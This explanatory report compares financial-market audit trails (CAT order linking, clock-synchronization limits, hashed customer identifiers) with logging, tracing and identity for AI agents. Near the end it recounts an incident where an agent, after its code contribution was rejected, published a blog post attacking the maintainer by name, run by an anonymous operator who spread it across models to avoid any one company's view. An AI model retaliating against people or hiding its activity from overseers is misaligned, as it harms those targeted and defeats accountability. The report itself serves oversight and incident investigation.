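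Agents can merge work in the same way. If five employees ask for supplies and a purchasing agent combines their requests into one order to a supplier, the order has five origins. An agent may also save a note during one task and act on it a week later in another. A log that allows only one origin per step would misrepresent the combined order and would probably miss the link between the two tasks.

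### Trace, span and parent identifiers

Software engineers faced the linking problem before there were AI agents, because a single click on a website can set off requests to dozens of programs. Their usual solution, unlike the daisy chain, is for the first program to create one identifier for the whole job and for every later program to copy it.

In OpenTelemetry, the monitoring standard, each operation produces a record called a span. For an agent, a span might cover one call to the model or one tool call. Each span contains a trace ID shared by the whole task, a span ID of its own, and a parent span ID, which identifies the operation that started it. An investigator can use the trace ID to find all the entries for one task and the parent IDs to arrange them in a tree. The tree can show, for instance, that a database query belonged to a subtask that one agent had handed to another, not to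 the main task. When an operation combines work from several others, its span can also link to any number of other spans, much like Firm C's list of customer orders.

When one program calls another over the web, the identifiers travel in a header, a line of technical information sent with the request. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, has defined a common header called traceparent, which contains the trace ID and the caller's span ID. The receiving program keeps the trace ID, creates a new span ID for its own work and records the caller's span as the parent. The software around the language model does all of this, and the identifiers normally aren't part of the model's input. The model therefore can't garble them, but it also can't pass them on if it contacts another agent by a route without such a header, such as ordinary email.

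In a hypothetical case, a retailer's employee tells the company's agent to sort out a late delivery. That agent delegates the job to a logistics company's agent, which looks up the customer's address and redirects the parcel to the wrong house.

| Company | Step | Span | Trace and parent if the identifier arrives | Trace and parent if it is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Employee's instruction | s1 | T-55, no parent | T-55, no parent |
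| Retailer | Agent delegates the job | s2 | T-55, parent s1 | T-55, parent s1 |
| Logistics company | Second agent accepts the job | s3 | T-55, parent s2 | T-90, no parent |
| Logistics company | Looks up the address | s4 | T-55, parent s3 | T-90, parent s3 |
| Logistics company | Redirects the parcel | s5 | T-55, parent s3 | T-90, parent s3 |

If the identifier arrives, an investigator with access to both logs can search for T-55 and get all five steps. If it does not, the retailer's trace ends with a delegation, the logistics company's trace begins with a request from outside, and the investigator has to match the two by their times and contents. This may be impossible if the retailer's agent delegated two hundred similar jobs that hour.

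An identifier can be lost because the logistics company's software doesn't support the header or because a security gateway removes it. It can also be dropped deliberately. The web standard allows a company to start a new trace for requests from outside, because accepting outsiders' identifiers gives them a way to interfere with its monitoring.

Unlike with Firm B's typo, nobody gets an error notice. Within one company, engineers can count the spans whose parent is missing. But after a restart at the company's border, T-90 has a proper first step and no missing parent, so it looks like a complete task. Neither company can therefore tell from its own log how often its traces break at the border. The CAT's processor can count broken links because it receives reports from both sides, but agent logs have no such common destination, so an industry-wide rate of broken agent traces would be hard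 to establish. The closest evidence is Nian and colleagues' criticism of how existing tools record handoffs, which is not a measured rate.

### What the agent protocols carry

Two protocols cover much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents from different developers give each other tasks.

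In the 2025 versions of MCP, every request that needs an answer has a number, so that the agent's software can match the answer to it. The number has to be unique only within one session, so two sessions can use the same number, just as two brokers can. A request can also carry a trace ID in an optional field for extra information, but the protocol does not require the agent's side to send one or the tool's side to store it.

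Bengio and colleagues describe how an agent can also use MCP to present credentials showing whom it acts for and what it may do. These credentials help establish who is responsible, but the same credential may cover hundreds of calls, so it does not show which task or step a particular call belonged to.

A2A comes closer to what an investigator needs. The agent that accepts a task gives it a task ID and returns that ID to the agent that asked. A context ID groups related tasks. The 2025 guidance for companies recommended passing the standard trace header as well. But A2A was designed to let agents work together without revealing their tools or internal workings to each other. The retailer would learn that the logistics company's agent had finished task 4417, but would not automatically learn about the address lookup.

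An A2A task ID could serve the same purpose as the routed order ID. Both companies already have the task ID at the handoff. If each stores it with the other's name and the date, an investigator can join T-55 to T-90 even though the trace header never arrived. For MCP, the companies would have to store the session along with the request number, as brokers and exchanges do.

### One shared identifier or a chain of pairs

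The SEC's 2010 proposal would have required one identifier to follow each order from beginning to end. The 2012 rule also allowed a series of identifiers, which permitted the daisy-chain approach.

A shared identifier takes much less work to use when everyone cooperates. No central processor has to match records, and an engineer can look at a trace while the task is still running. But every company along the way has to pass on a number that someone else created. If the second of five companies drops it, the records of the last three can no longer be linked to the start, even if those three did everything correctly. A shared identifier also lets the companies that receive it link their records to each other's. If Firm B had to send the same number to both exchanges, they could compare records and learn that their orders were part of a larger one. Two suppliers could do the same with requests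 from one customer's agent.

In a daisy chain, each firm has to agree only with its immediate neighbors, and a broken link affects one connection, which the firms can repair afterwards. However, the method requires a central body that collects everything. The CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024, and a trading industry group told the SEC that the CAT's linking processes were "overly complex and costly". The SEC has asked whether regulators could do some of the linking, and whether both sides of a handoff need to report it. Dropping one side's report would save money, but it would also remove the comparison that exposed R-820.

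A central collection of agent logs seems unlikely soon. Far more companies would have to contribute than in the stock market, and the logs would contain emails, medical questions and source code. Bengio and colleagues assign the task of keeping records coherent across agents and organizations to the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that gives agents work and passes results between them. That makes sense if one company runs this software for all the agents. But in the parcel case, the retailer and the logistics company each run their own, and neither can make the other keep a trace ID.

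Combining shared trace IDs with handoff numbers looks more practical. Companies would use a shared trace ID inside their own systems and with partners they trust. Whenever a task passed from one company to another, both would also store a handoff number. This keeps the daisy chain's pairs without its central database. After an incident, an investigator would ask the retailer for its handoff number and then ask the logistics company for the trace that contains it. She would need either the authority to get records from both companies or their cooperation, whereas the SEC already has that authority over brokers.

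Without a central processor, a mismatch might also go unnoticed until someone needed the link. Partners could catch many such faults in advance by sending a test task to each other and comparing what each had stored. Brokers can do something similar in the CAT's test environment, where they can check their links before they report real orders, provided both firms submit their test data.

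## Clock synchronization and the order of events

The daisy chain connects the 200 shares on Exchange Y to Firm A's customer. It also puts some events in order, since Firm A must have sent the order before Firm B received it. But it can't show whether that order came before or after an unrelated customer's order at another broker, because no message connects the two. To determine that, regulators have to compare timestamps from different computers, whose clocks never agree exactly.

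### How a computer keeps time

Most computers keep time by counting the vibrations of a quartz crystal, whose rate varies slightly with temperature and age. An error of ten parts per million is not unusual and amounts to almost 0.9 seconds a day. Two clocks with this error in opposite directions drift apart twice as fast.

To correct the drift, a computer regularly requests the time from a time server. Suppose its own clock reads 12:00:00.000 when the request leaves and 12:00:00.040 when the reply arrives, and the reply gives the server's time as 12:00:00.070. The round trip took 40 milliseconds (thousandths of a second). Assuming each direction took 20, the computer adds 20 milliseconds to the server's time and moves its clock forward by 50 milliseconds, to 12:00:00.090. But if the request took 5 milliseconds and the reply 35, the correct time is 12:00:00.105, and the clock is still 15 milliseconds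 slow.

Better equipment can't remove this problem without better knowledge of the delay, as Lombardi, Novick and colleagues (2016) explain in *Accurate, Traceable, and Verifiable Time Synchronization for World Financial Markets*. Two of the four worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which keeps official US time, and two at Perseus, a company that distributes NIST time to financial firms. They report that the time signals NIST sends the public over the internet, radio and telephone are typically accurate to no better than one millisecond when they reach the user.

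For stock exchanges, NIST therefore installs an atomic clock in the same data center as the trading computers. NIST times the same GPS satellite signals against this clock and against the one in its own laboratory, then subtracts one reading from the other to find the difference between the two clocks. Software corrects the data center clock every ten minutes and normally keeps it within 50 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) of NIST time.

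### The limits in the US and the EU

Brokers once stamped paper orders with mechanical clocks, some of which were precise only to the minute. In 1998 a rule that accompanied OATS required clocks to stay within three seconds of NIST time. FINRA reduced the limit to one second in 2008 and, for computer clocks, to 50 milliseconds from February 2017.

Most broker clocks that record events for the CAT must now stay within 50 milliseconds of NIST time, according to the CAT NMS Plan's *What are the CAT clock synchronization standards for CAT Reporters?* Exchange clocks must stay within 100 microseconds (millionths of a second), a limit 500 times tighter. Clocks used only to record manual events, or only to record when a broker divided shares among customers' accounts, may be off by up to one second.

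Brokers must also document their procedures and log each synchronization and its result. In separate CAT NMS Plan guidance, *What clock synchronization procedures are required*, the exchanges and FINRA say they expect brokers to synchronize their clocks before the market opens every business day, check them again at set intervals and log every failure to stay within the limit. These checks matter because a clock that is correct at the opening but drifts by ten parts per million would be off by more than 50 milliseconds after about 83 minutes.

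The SEC's November 2026 proposal would change little about clock synchronization. As Legis1 describes it, firms would keep the limits of 50 milliseconds and one second, check their clocks before the market opens and during the day, and store the synchronization logs for at least three years. The exchanges and FINRA already expect much of this, and the proposal would make it a federal requirement.

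The EU's limits depend more on the type of trading. The current rules are in Delegated Regulation 2025/1155, which appeared in the EU's Official Journal on November 3, 2025, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ* (2025). On March 2, 2026, the regulation's clock rules replaced those from a 2017 regulation (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation*, 2025).

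| Market and reporter | Activity | Maximum clock error |
|---|---|---|
| US exchanges | Electronic events | 100 microseconds |
| US brokers | Electronic events | 50 milliseconds |
| US exchanges and brokers | Manual events | 1 second |
| EU trading venues | Systems that respond within 1 millisecond | 100 microseconds |
| EU trading venues | Slower electronic systems | 1 millisecond |
| Members of EU venues | High-frequency algorithmic trading | 100 microseconds |
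| EU venues and their members | Voice trading, quotes that need a human reply, negotiated trades | 1 second |

The EU measures clocks against Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world standard. NIST's version of UTC rarely differed from that standard by more than 20 nanoseconds in the decade to 2015, so the two references are practically the same.

The European Commission requires members of a trading venue to synchronize their clocks to UTC, but it does not specify how closely for automated trading that is too slow to count as high-frequency. The draft that Lombardi and colleagues described in 2016 set a limit of one millisecond for such trading. It is unclear what limit applies now, or whether the omission was deliberate.

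The EU regulates the precision of timestamps as well as the accuracy of clocks. High-frequency traders must record time in steps of 0.1 microseconds or smaller. The older table, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reproduces in its handbook, allowed steps of one microsecond. In the US, the CAT plan required milliseconds, or a finer unit if the firm already used one. Finer timestamps help to order events recorded by a single clock, but they don't synchronize separate clocks.

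### What two timestamps can prove

Suppose an investigator suspects that Firm D bought shares because it had learned of a large order that a customer had just placed with Firm A. Firm D's log shows its purchase order leaving at 10:00:00.000, and Firm A's log shows the customer's order arriving at 10:00:00.060. Firm D seems to have sent its order 60 milliseconds too early to have known about the customer's order.

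But each clock may be wrong by 50 milliseconds in either direction. Firm D's order may have left as late as 10:00:00.050, and the customer's may have arrived as early as 10:00:00.010. Firm D could therefore have acted up to 40 milliseconds after the customer's order arrived, which is plenty of time for a computer. The timestamps prove the order of events only if they are further apart than the two maximum errors added together:

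- two brokers: 50 + 50 = 100 milliseconds
- a broker and an exchange: 50 + 0.1 = 50.1 milliseconds
- two exchanges: 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 milliseconds

Stamps that record only whole milliseconds can add up to one more millisecond of doubt.

Most clocks are probably well inside their limits most of the time, so a 60-millisecond gap is still some evidence. If the synchronization logs show that both firms measured their clocks just before the trades and found errors of no more than 5 milliseconds, the investigator can be fairly confident that Firm D acted first.

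An exchange's record may settle the question. Suppose the exchange's clock is accurate to within 0.1 milliseconds and it recorded receiving Firm D's order at 10:00:00.001. Firm D must then have sent the order before 10:00:00.0011, almost 9 milliseconds before the customer's order could have reached Firm A. The investigator gets a better answer by combining an accurate clock with the fact that a firm must send an order before the exchange can receive it.

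These margins are large compared with the speed of trading. Computers make decisions and trade within microseconds, according to Lombardi and colleagues, and the European Commission notes that high-frequency techniques can produce several thousand orders a second. At 5,000 orders a second, 500 fall within 100 milliseconds.

### The dispute over tighter limits

Lombardi and colleagues illustrate the danger of imprecise timestamps with the example of a small investor who tries to buy 100 shares at $19.25. A moment later, a hedge fund orders a million shares. The exchange executes the large order first, and the price rises to $19.40. If the exchange stamps orders only to the second, both may have the same timestamp, and an auditor can't prove which arrived first. This is a good argument against one-second timestamps, but a weaker one against the current rules for brokers, because an auditor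 would use the exchange's records to determine which order arrived first.

Critics of the CAT were more concerned about the gap between brokers' and exchanges' clocks. After the SEC approved the plan in November 2016, WatersTechnology's *Clock Synchronization for CAT Plan Still Lacking, Sources Say* reported that many people involved thought regulators had not gone far enough. They questioned whether the data could be accurate when the clocks could differ so much. Markets Media's *SEC Tightens Clock Sync Mandate* had already contrasted the US limit with the EU's "much more granular approach".

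A-Team Insight quoted Jock Percy, the chief executive of Perseus, as saying that firms with high compliance costs would make no extra effort to record details that nobody required. His company sells timing services, so he had an interest in stricter rules, but his point is plausible.

It is true mainly of records kept for regulators. Firms do want accurate time for their own trading, because they measure how long their orders take to reach an exchange and try to beat their competitors. In a March notice in the Federal Register (2026), a Cboe stock exchange proposed a clock service, citing its participants' demand for more precise synchronization. A firm can buy such a service for its fastest systems and still run its other reporting systems near the 50-millisecond limit.

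The main argument against tighter limits is cost. Some firms opposed even the 50-millisecond limit when FINRA proposed it in 2014. The European Commission says it matched the required accuracy to the type of activity to avoid unnecessary operating costs. It adds that a more accurate clock would not necessarily improve the record of trades agreed by voice or negotiation, because time passes between the trade and its entry into the system.

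A public time service can meet a 50-millisecond limit, at least over a good connection, but not a 100-microsecond one. NIST's own installations give some idea of what the tighter limit might cost, though they are far more accurate than it requires. They need an atomic clock in the data center, a GPS antenna on the roof, sometimes more than 100 meters of cable, and a ten-day calibration before delivery. Large high-speed traders can spread such costs over far more trades than a small broker can.

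Cutting the brokers' limit from 50 milliseconds to 5 looks more attractive than applying the exchanges' limit to every broker. It would reduce the uncertainty between two brokers' timestamps from 100 milliseconds to 10, probably without an atomic clock at each firm. Monitoring every reporting system and documenting its accuracy would still cost money, and Lombardi and colleagues say that such documentation is usually impossible with the public time services alone. The tighter limit would not help much with spoofing, for which 50 milliseconds is already accurate enough because the pattern usually unfolds over seconds or minutes.

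### Recording order without time

Within one system, a counter often works better than a clock for ordering events. An exchange that processes the orders for a stock in a single queue can number them as they arrive, so order 4,017 came before order 4,018 even if both have the same timestamp. A counter also only goes up, while a correction can set a clock backward and give a later event an earlier timestamp.

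Separate systems have no common counter. In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport described a way for them to number events consistently by using the messages they already send each other. Each system keeps its own counter and follows two rules:

1. Before each event, including sending a message, add one to the counter. Attach the new number to any message sent.
2. On receiving a message, take the larger of your own counter and the number in the message, then add one.

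The second rule ensures that the receipt of a message always has a higher number than its sending. Lamport called the result a logical clock, though it doesn't measure time.

Suppose that, in the case of the misdirected parcel, the retailer's agent asks the logistics company's agent to redirect the parcel. The logistics company's agent then instructs a depot run by a third company, and the depot confirms to the retailer. The logistics company's counter starts at 4 because of earlier work, and the other two start at 0. The logistics company's clock is two seconds slow, and the other two clocks are right.

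| Step | Local clock | Lamport number |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's agent sends the request | 10:00:00.0 | 1 |
| Logistics agent receives it | 9:59:58.3 | 5 |
| Logistics agent instructs the depot | 9:59:59.0 | 6 |
| Depot receives the instruction | 10:00:01.2 | 7 |
| Depot sends a confirmation | 10:00:01.5 | 8 |
| Retailer's agent receives it | 10:00:01.7 | 9 |

According to the clocks, the logistics agent received the request before the retailer's agent sent it. The Lamport numbers give the correct order, and would even if the slow clock were wrong by a week.

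However, they do not always show which event came first. Suppose the customer corrects her address with the retailer at 10:00:00.5, and the retailer never passes the correction on. The retailer gives that event number 2. The instruction to the depot has number 6, but this does not prove that the correction came first. An event has a lower number than any event it led to through a chain of messages, but it can also have a lower number than events it did not lead to.

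Vector clocks, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s, show this by keeping a separate count for each system. If the counts are listed in the order retailer, logistics company, depot, the correction would have (2, 0, 0) and the instruction (1, 6, 0). The correction has the higher retailer count, and the instruction has the higher logistics count. When neither list is at least as high as the other in every position, no recorded chain of messages connects the events. The logistics agent therefore could not have learned of the correction through these messages, although it remains unclear which event happened first.

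Logical clocks could not replace synchronized clocks in the stock market for the same reason. Firm A's customer and Firm D may never exchange a message, yet the regulator needs to know which of them acted first. From a vector clock, the regulator would learn only that the records don't connect them.

### Timing inside an agent's own log

The software that runs an agent can number every event in a task, and parent identifiers show which step started which. With both, an investigator can answer most questions about order without a clock. In the email case, the investigator needs to know whether the human approved the final draft or an earlier one. If the last edit is event 6, the approval is event 7 and the sending is event 8, the approval came after the last edit. The log should also identify the draft the human saw, since an old version may still have been open on the screen.

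Parent identifiers do not show the order of tool calls that an agent makes at the same time. If one call reads a customer's address while another changes it, both have the same parent, so the log must include something else to show which finished first. Numbering each request and result helps, but the numbers show only the order in which the agent's software sent and received them. The database may have handled the calls in a different order, so its own sequence numbers would be better evidence.

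Deployers should also decide what a timestamp refers to. The timestamp on a tool call could record when the model finished writing the request, when the software sent it, when the tool carried it out, when the result came back, or when the logging service stored the entry. These times could be several seconds apart on a slow connection. The EU's clock rules require trading firms to identify the exact point at which their systems apply a timestamp and to show that this point stays the same. Agent logs would benefit from the same practice, though this is an inference from the trading rules. The software should always supply the time, because a time the model writes may be a guess.

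### Matching an agent's log with other records

Clock error also matters when investigators compare an agent's log with those of banks, websites or other agents. Suppose an employee revokes an agent's permission to make payments at 14:00:05 by the company's clock, and the bank records receiving a payment instruction from the agent at 14:00:02. If both clocks are within one second of UTC, they can disagree by at most two seconds, so the payment came first. But if nobody has checked the company's clock and it is four seconds fast, the employee revoked permission at 14:00:01, and the agent paid without it.

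One second is a very loose limit by market standards, but it would be enough here. Many agents take seconds or minutes over a step, so a deployer would rarely need accuracy of 100 microseconds. The EU's principle of matching accuracy to activity would suit agents well, with a limit of one second for human approvals, perhaps 50 milliseconds for ordinary tool calls, and a tighter limit for agents that trade or negotiate at high speed. These figures are suggestions based on the market rules, not an existing standard for agents.

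Large computing companies can already synchronize clocks to well within 50 milliseconds. In 2012 Google's engineers reported that the clocks used by its Spanner database typically had an error bound of between one and seven milliseconds. Spanner makes this uncertainty explicit by representing the current time as a range that should contain the true time. These figures come from one company's well-equipped data centers, so they are weak evidence about the clock on a small vendor's server or an employee's laptop. Brokers must log their clock checks, but deployers of agents generally don't have to, so there is little basis for estimating how far the clocks used for agent logs disagree.

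Investigators can sometimes estimate a clock's error afterwards from message timestamps. In the parcel case, the retailer's request left at 10:00:00.0 and arrived at 9:59:58.3 by the logistics company's clock, so that clock was at least 1.7 seconds slow. The company's instruction left at 9:59:59.0 by the same clock and reached the depot at 10:00:01.2, so the clock was at most 2.2 seconds slow. The instruction actually left between 10:00:00.7 and 10:00:01.2.

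The customer had corrected her address at 10:00:00.5. The retailer had the right address at least 0.2 seconds before the wrong instruction went out, although the raw timestamps put the correction 1.5 seconds after the instruction. This calculation assumes that the retailer's and the depot's clocks were right and that both the sender and the receiver recorded each message. It also gives a narrow range only when messages travel quickly. If the instruction had waited ten minutes in a queue, the depot's record would be almost useless for checking the clock.

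## Identifying the person, account or agent behind an action

An investigator with linked and accurately timed records can trace the 200 canceled shares on Exchange Y to an account at Firm A. She still can't tell whether the same customer was selling on Exchange X at that moment through another broker, Firm E. To find out, she needs both brokers' reports to use the same code for the customer, even though neither broker knows how the other identifies its customers.

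### Codes for brokers, accounts and traders

US regulators rely on four main codes.

| Code | What it identifies | Who assigns it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRD number | A broker | The Central Registration Depository, the industry's registration system | Anyone |
| Firm-designated ID | One trading account at one broker | The broker | The broker and regulators |
| Large-trader number | A person or firm that trades in large volumes, at any broker | The SEC | The trader, its brokers and regulators |
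| Customer identifier | One customer, at any broker | The CAT's processor | Regulators |

The CAT NMS Plan's *Reference Database Technical Specifications* (2026), the manual for reporting accounts and customers, requires a broker to use the same firm-designated ID for an account in all its systems and with all its vendors. The broker can't use the customer's real account number as the ID, and may change the ID only in a few situations, such as a move to new software. Sometimes the ID stands for something other than an account, such as when an employee places one order for several clients and no account number is available yet.

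Brokers also report the customers for each account. The SEC's definition of a customer includes the account holder and anyone else who may give the broker trading instructions. If an account holder at Firm A lets her brother trade in her account, Firm A reports both of them. But an order report identifies the account, so it shows that either of them could have placed the order, but not which one did.

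The large-trader number identifies whoever makes the trading decisions. According to the SEC, a person or firm must register after trading two million shares or $20 million worth in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million worth in a calendar month. The trader then gives its number to every broker it uses. A manager who makes trading decisions for forty funds has one number, even though each fund is a separate customer. The Financial Information Forum argued that the customer identifier had made the large-trader number unnecessary in the CAT. The SEC kept the number in January 2026, partly because it helps regulators recognize companies with many sub-accounts.

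### How the processor creates a customer identifier

Under the original plan, brokers would have sent customers' social security numbers to the CAT. The SEC's *Order Granting Conditional Exemptive Relief* (2020) dropped that requirement, because a single database of investors' numbers would have been a gift to identity thieves. The security chiefs of the CAT and the exchanges had worked out a replacement with experts from the brokerage industry. For the customer at Firm A, it works like this:

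1. Firm A runs her social security number through SHA-256, a public hash function. A hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to calculate the input from the string. The CAT calls the result a transformed identifier.
2. Firm A sends the transformed identifier to an isolated subsystem and the account details to a different one. Both files contain the same record number, so that the processor can match them later.
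3. The isolated subsystem checks whether it has received this transformed identifier before. If so, it retrieves the existing customer identifier. If not, it creates one.
4. It passes the customer identifier and the record number to the other subsystem, which attaches the identifier to the account.

Firm E gets the same hash from the same social security number, so the processor attaches the same customer identifier to her account there. Neither broker receives that identifier. A regulator who already has her social security number, perhaps from a tip, can enter it and find her trades at both firms.

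### Why the hash is weak by itself

An attacker who has stolen a transformed identifier can hash every possible social security number with SHA-256 and look for a match. She doesn't need to search all 2²⁵⁶ possible SHA-256 outputs, which would be infeasible.

Nine digits allow at most a billion numbers. The CAT rejects some of these, such as numbers that start with 000 or 666, which leaves about 988 million. A computer that calculates ten million hashes a second would try all one billion in 100 seconds, and a good graphics card would need less than a second. An attacker could also calculate the hashes once and save them in a table. At 32 bytes for each hash and 4 for each number, the full table would need 36 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

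The processor's own checks illustrate the problem. They test whether a transformed identifier came from a valid social security number. Because a hash doesn't reveal its input, the processor can presumably do this only by hashing numbers in advance and comparing the results.

Systems usually protect hashed passwords with a salt, a random value added to each input before hashing. This would not work here if each broker chose its own salt, because Firms A and E would then produce different hashes for the same customer. A secret key shared by all brokers would preserve the match, but every broker or its vendor would have to store it, and one leak would remove the protection.

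The actual design uses neither a salt nor a key in the broker's step, so someone who stole the table of transformed identifiers could recover nearly all the US customers' social security numbers within minutes. For the processor's step, the CAT NMS Plan names no method or key, but it specifies a "cryptographically randomized" code that nobody can reverse. Someone who stole only the order data would find it very hard to get from customer identifiers to social security numbers.

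The Financial Information Forum made this objection in 2025 and asked the CAT to stop keeping transformed identifiers in their current form. The exchanges and FINRA replied that without them the processor couldn't recognize a returning customer and would issue a new customer identifier with every report. They added that the table is in an isolated database, separate from other customer information. The SEC accepted both arguments in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026) and noted that only a few pre-approved staff can get temporary access, strictly for operational problems.

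The processor must keep something to match against, as the exchanges say, but it doesn't have to be the plain hash. The isolated subsystem could apply its own secret key to each incoming hash and store only the result, with the key in separate hardware. It could still match returning customers, and a thief would need both the stored results and the key. In April 2026 the SEC asked the public to suggest improvements or alternatives to the process. The exchanges and FINRA had already asked for comments on abolishing customer identifiers to save money, but had not formally proposed it.

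### Customers with several codes, and codes with several customers

The method depends on each customer having one official number, which is often untrue of foreigners. Suppose a Brazilian investor gives Firm A her passport and Firm E her national tax number. Under the CAT's rules, brokers should use a national registration or tax number over a passport, and a passport over a driver's license. Firm A has only her passport, so she ends up with two customer identifiers even though both brokers follow the rules.

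The SEC acknowledged this fault when it approved the current design. The same amendment removed from the CAT the names, addresses and birth years that regulators could previously compare to find such duplicates. Regulators can still see that a trade came from a foreign customer and can ask brokers for names. However, they can't use one of the investor's codes to find the other, so they may have to ask more brokers, and the SEC conceded that this could delay "swift and covert actions" to protect US markets. A manipulator could also easily exploit the fault by showing different documents to different brokers.

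Companies can have the same problem. A global system of legal entity identifiers issues unique codes to companies, but many companies don't have one. Of the 143,793 foreign companies and other legal entities that the exchanges counted in the CAT, about three quarters had neither this code nor a US employer number.

Several customers can also share a code. The CAT NMS Plan's *How must Industry Members report an FDID Record to CAIS* discusses a person with two trusts that use her social security number for tax purposes. Identical numbers give identical hashes, so the customer identifier alone isn't enough to distinguish the person from her trusts in the CAT.

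A typing error is harder to notice. If Firm A enters one wrong digit, the resulting hash is completely different but looks just as valid, and it may belong to someone else. According to the SEC's 2020 order, automatic checks can catch a malformed number but not a well-formed number that belongs to the wrong person. Firm A never sees the resulting customer identifier, so it can't catch the mistake there either.

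When a broker finds an error, it must report why the number changed. If a customer replaced her passport, the broker links the old transformed identifier to the new one. If the old number was never hers, the broker ends that association and creates no link. The market rules suggest that agent logs need the same distinction. Records under an old identifier still belong to an agent that has since received a new one, but not to an agent that was named by mistake.

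### How the EU identifies trading algorithms

None of the four US codes identifies the program that chose a trade, and Rule 613 doesn't require a code that does. FINRA instead requires the people who design or significantly change trading algorithms to register with it.

The EU requires investment firms to identify the algorithms behind a trade. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/590, which took effect in January 2018, a firm's trade report has separate fields for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and the one that controlled the execution. If a fund manager's algorithm decides to buy 50,000 shares and a different algorithm splits the order and chooses the exchanges, the firm reports a code for each algorithm. If an employee made the investment decision, the firm reports that person's national identifier instead. The decision field applies when the firm trades for itself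 or has discretion over a client's money, not when a client tells it what to buy. A companion regulation requires trading venues to keep similar fields for orders, including those that are never executed.

The identifier a firm assigns to an algorithm must be unique to one set of code or one trading strategy. The firm must use it consistently and never reuse it for another algorithm. If several people or algorithms contributed to the execution, the firm names the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set beforehand.

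This is the closest market precedent for naming an AI agent, and the two fields would suit agents that delegate. In the parcel case, the retailer's agent decided that the delivery needed attention, and the logistics company's agent chose the address. A log with a single "agent" field would omit one of them. The rule about primary responsibility is less suitable, because agent incidents often have several contributors and a log can list them all.

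The EU system relies on trust in the firm, which chooses the code for each algorithm, decides in most cases when a modified algorithm counts as a new one, and has to explain to the regulator what the code refers to. Regulators can accept this because they license the firm and can inspect its programs. For an agent, the code would have to cover more than software, and a deployer should issue a new one whenever the model, system prompt or tools change.

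### What an agent's identity includes

"Which agent did this?" can mean at least four things. In the case of the misdirected email, they would be:

| What to identify | In the email case | Why it matters | Nearest market code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The release that wrote the drafts | Other deployers may have the same fault | EU algorithm code |
| Instance | The running copy that handled this task, with its prompt, tools and memory | Someone may need to stop or examine this copy | None |
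| Deployer | The company | It can change the agent and answer for it | Broker's CRD number |
| Person represented | The employee | Her permissions limit what the agent may do | Customer identifier |

The market comparisons in the table are inferences. An agent instance has no good counterpart in markets because it may exist for forty seconds, while a trading account can last for decades.

Logs often confuse the last row with the others. If the agent logs in with the employee's password, the email provider records only the employee. A similar problem arises when the customer shares her account with her brother, but the CAT at least records that he has access.

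### Proposals for agent identifiers

The best-known proposal is *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Chan, Kolt and colleagues. They would give each instance of an AI system an identifier, and an instance could be as small as one chat session. Anyone dealing with the instance could then get information about it, which could include safety certifications or a contact who can shut the system down. They compare this to aviation, where an identifier picks out one Boeing 747 and also leads to information about other 747s. One reason they give is that, without identifiers, an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident. They consider identifiers most justified where an AI system can have a large effect, for example by making payments or contacting people, and don't call for them everywhere.

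An identifier of this kind need not reveal who is responsible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) therefore treats "identity binding", which ties an agent or its actions to a legal person, as a separate function.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) describes how to record which user an agent is acting for. It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind most "log in with" buttons. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third specifies what the user has authorized the agent to do. A service that receives all three can record that the agent acted for the user, instead of logging the action as the user's own.

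A 2020 OAuth standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, already defines a token with one field for the person represented and another for the program acting for her. If that program hands the work to another, the new token can list the current program, with the earlier one nested inside its entry. Under the standard, services are supposed to ignore earlier programs when they decide whether to grant access. But an investigator would want to see those programs, so services should log all the information in the token, though not the token itself, which a thief could reuse.

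An IETF working group on "web bot auth" is developing a way for automated visitors to identify themselves to websites. A bot's operator publishes a public key, and its software signs each request with the matching private key. The website can then verify whose key signed the request, but doesn't necessarily learn which person the agent represents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft submitted to the IETF in early 2026, treats an agent like any other running program and combines existing standards instead of inventing new ones. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it has no official standing unless the IETF adopts it.

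NIST, which also develops US cybersecurity guidance, was at an early stage of its work on agent identity in February 2026. Its cybersecurity center published a concept paper proposing a project to demonstrate how organizations could identify agents, control their access and audit their actions. The center asked the public whether an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on the task, and what information the identity should include. In the same month, NIST announced a wider initiative on agent standards.

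Industry groups have mostly reached similar conclusions. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, warned against agents that impersonate their users and recommended explicit delegation in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025). Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has the user sign a digital "mandate" stating what an agent may buy. Identification may spread fastest in payments, because card networks, like exchanges, can refuse to deal with outsiders.

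### An agent whose operator nobody knew

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an account named MJ Rathbun. The account belonged to an AI agent that ran on OpenClaw, a free program for running agents on one's own computer. The agent responded with a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name, accused him of prejudice and speculated about his motives.

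Shambaugh described the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). He could not find out who was running the agent, and asked the operator to come forward. Some days later the operator contacted him, still anonymously, and described the agent as a social experiment. The agent ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

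The agent had an identifier, the account name it used for both its code and its blog, and anyone could read its public activity. But the identifier wasn't linked to a person, as if the CAT contained a firm-designated ID with no broker to ask about it. A court could perhaps have obtained email addresses or payment details from the code-hosting site and the model companies, but a volunteer with a complaint could not. His only way to get the agent stopped was to appeal to its unknown operator.

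### Objections to agent identifiers

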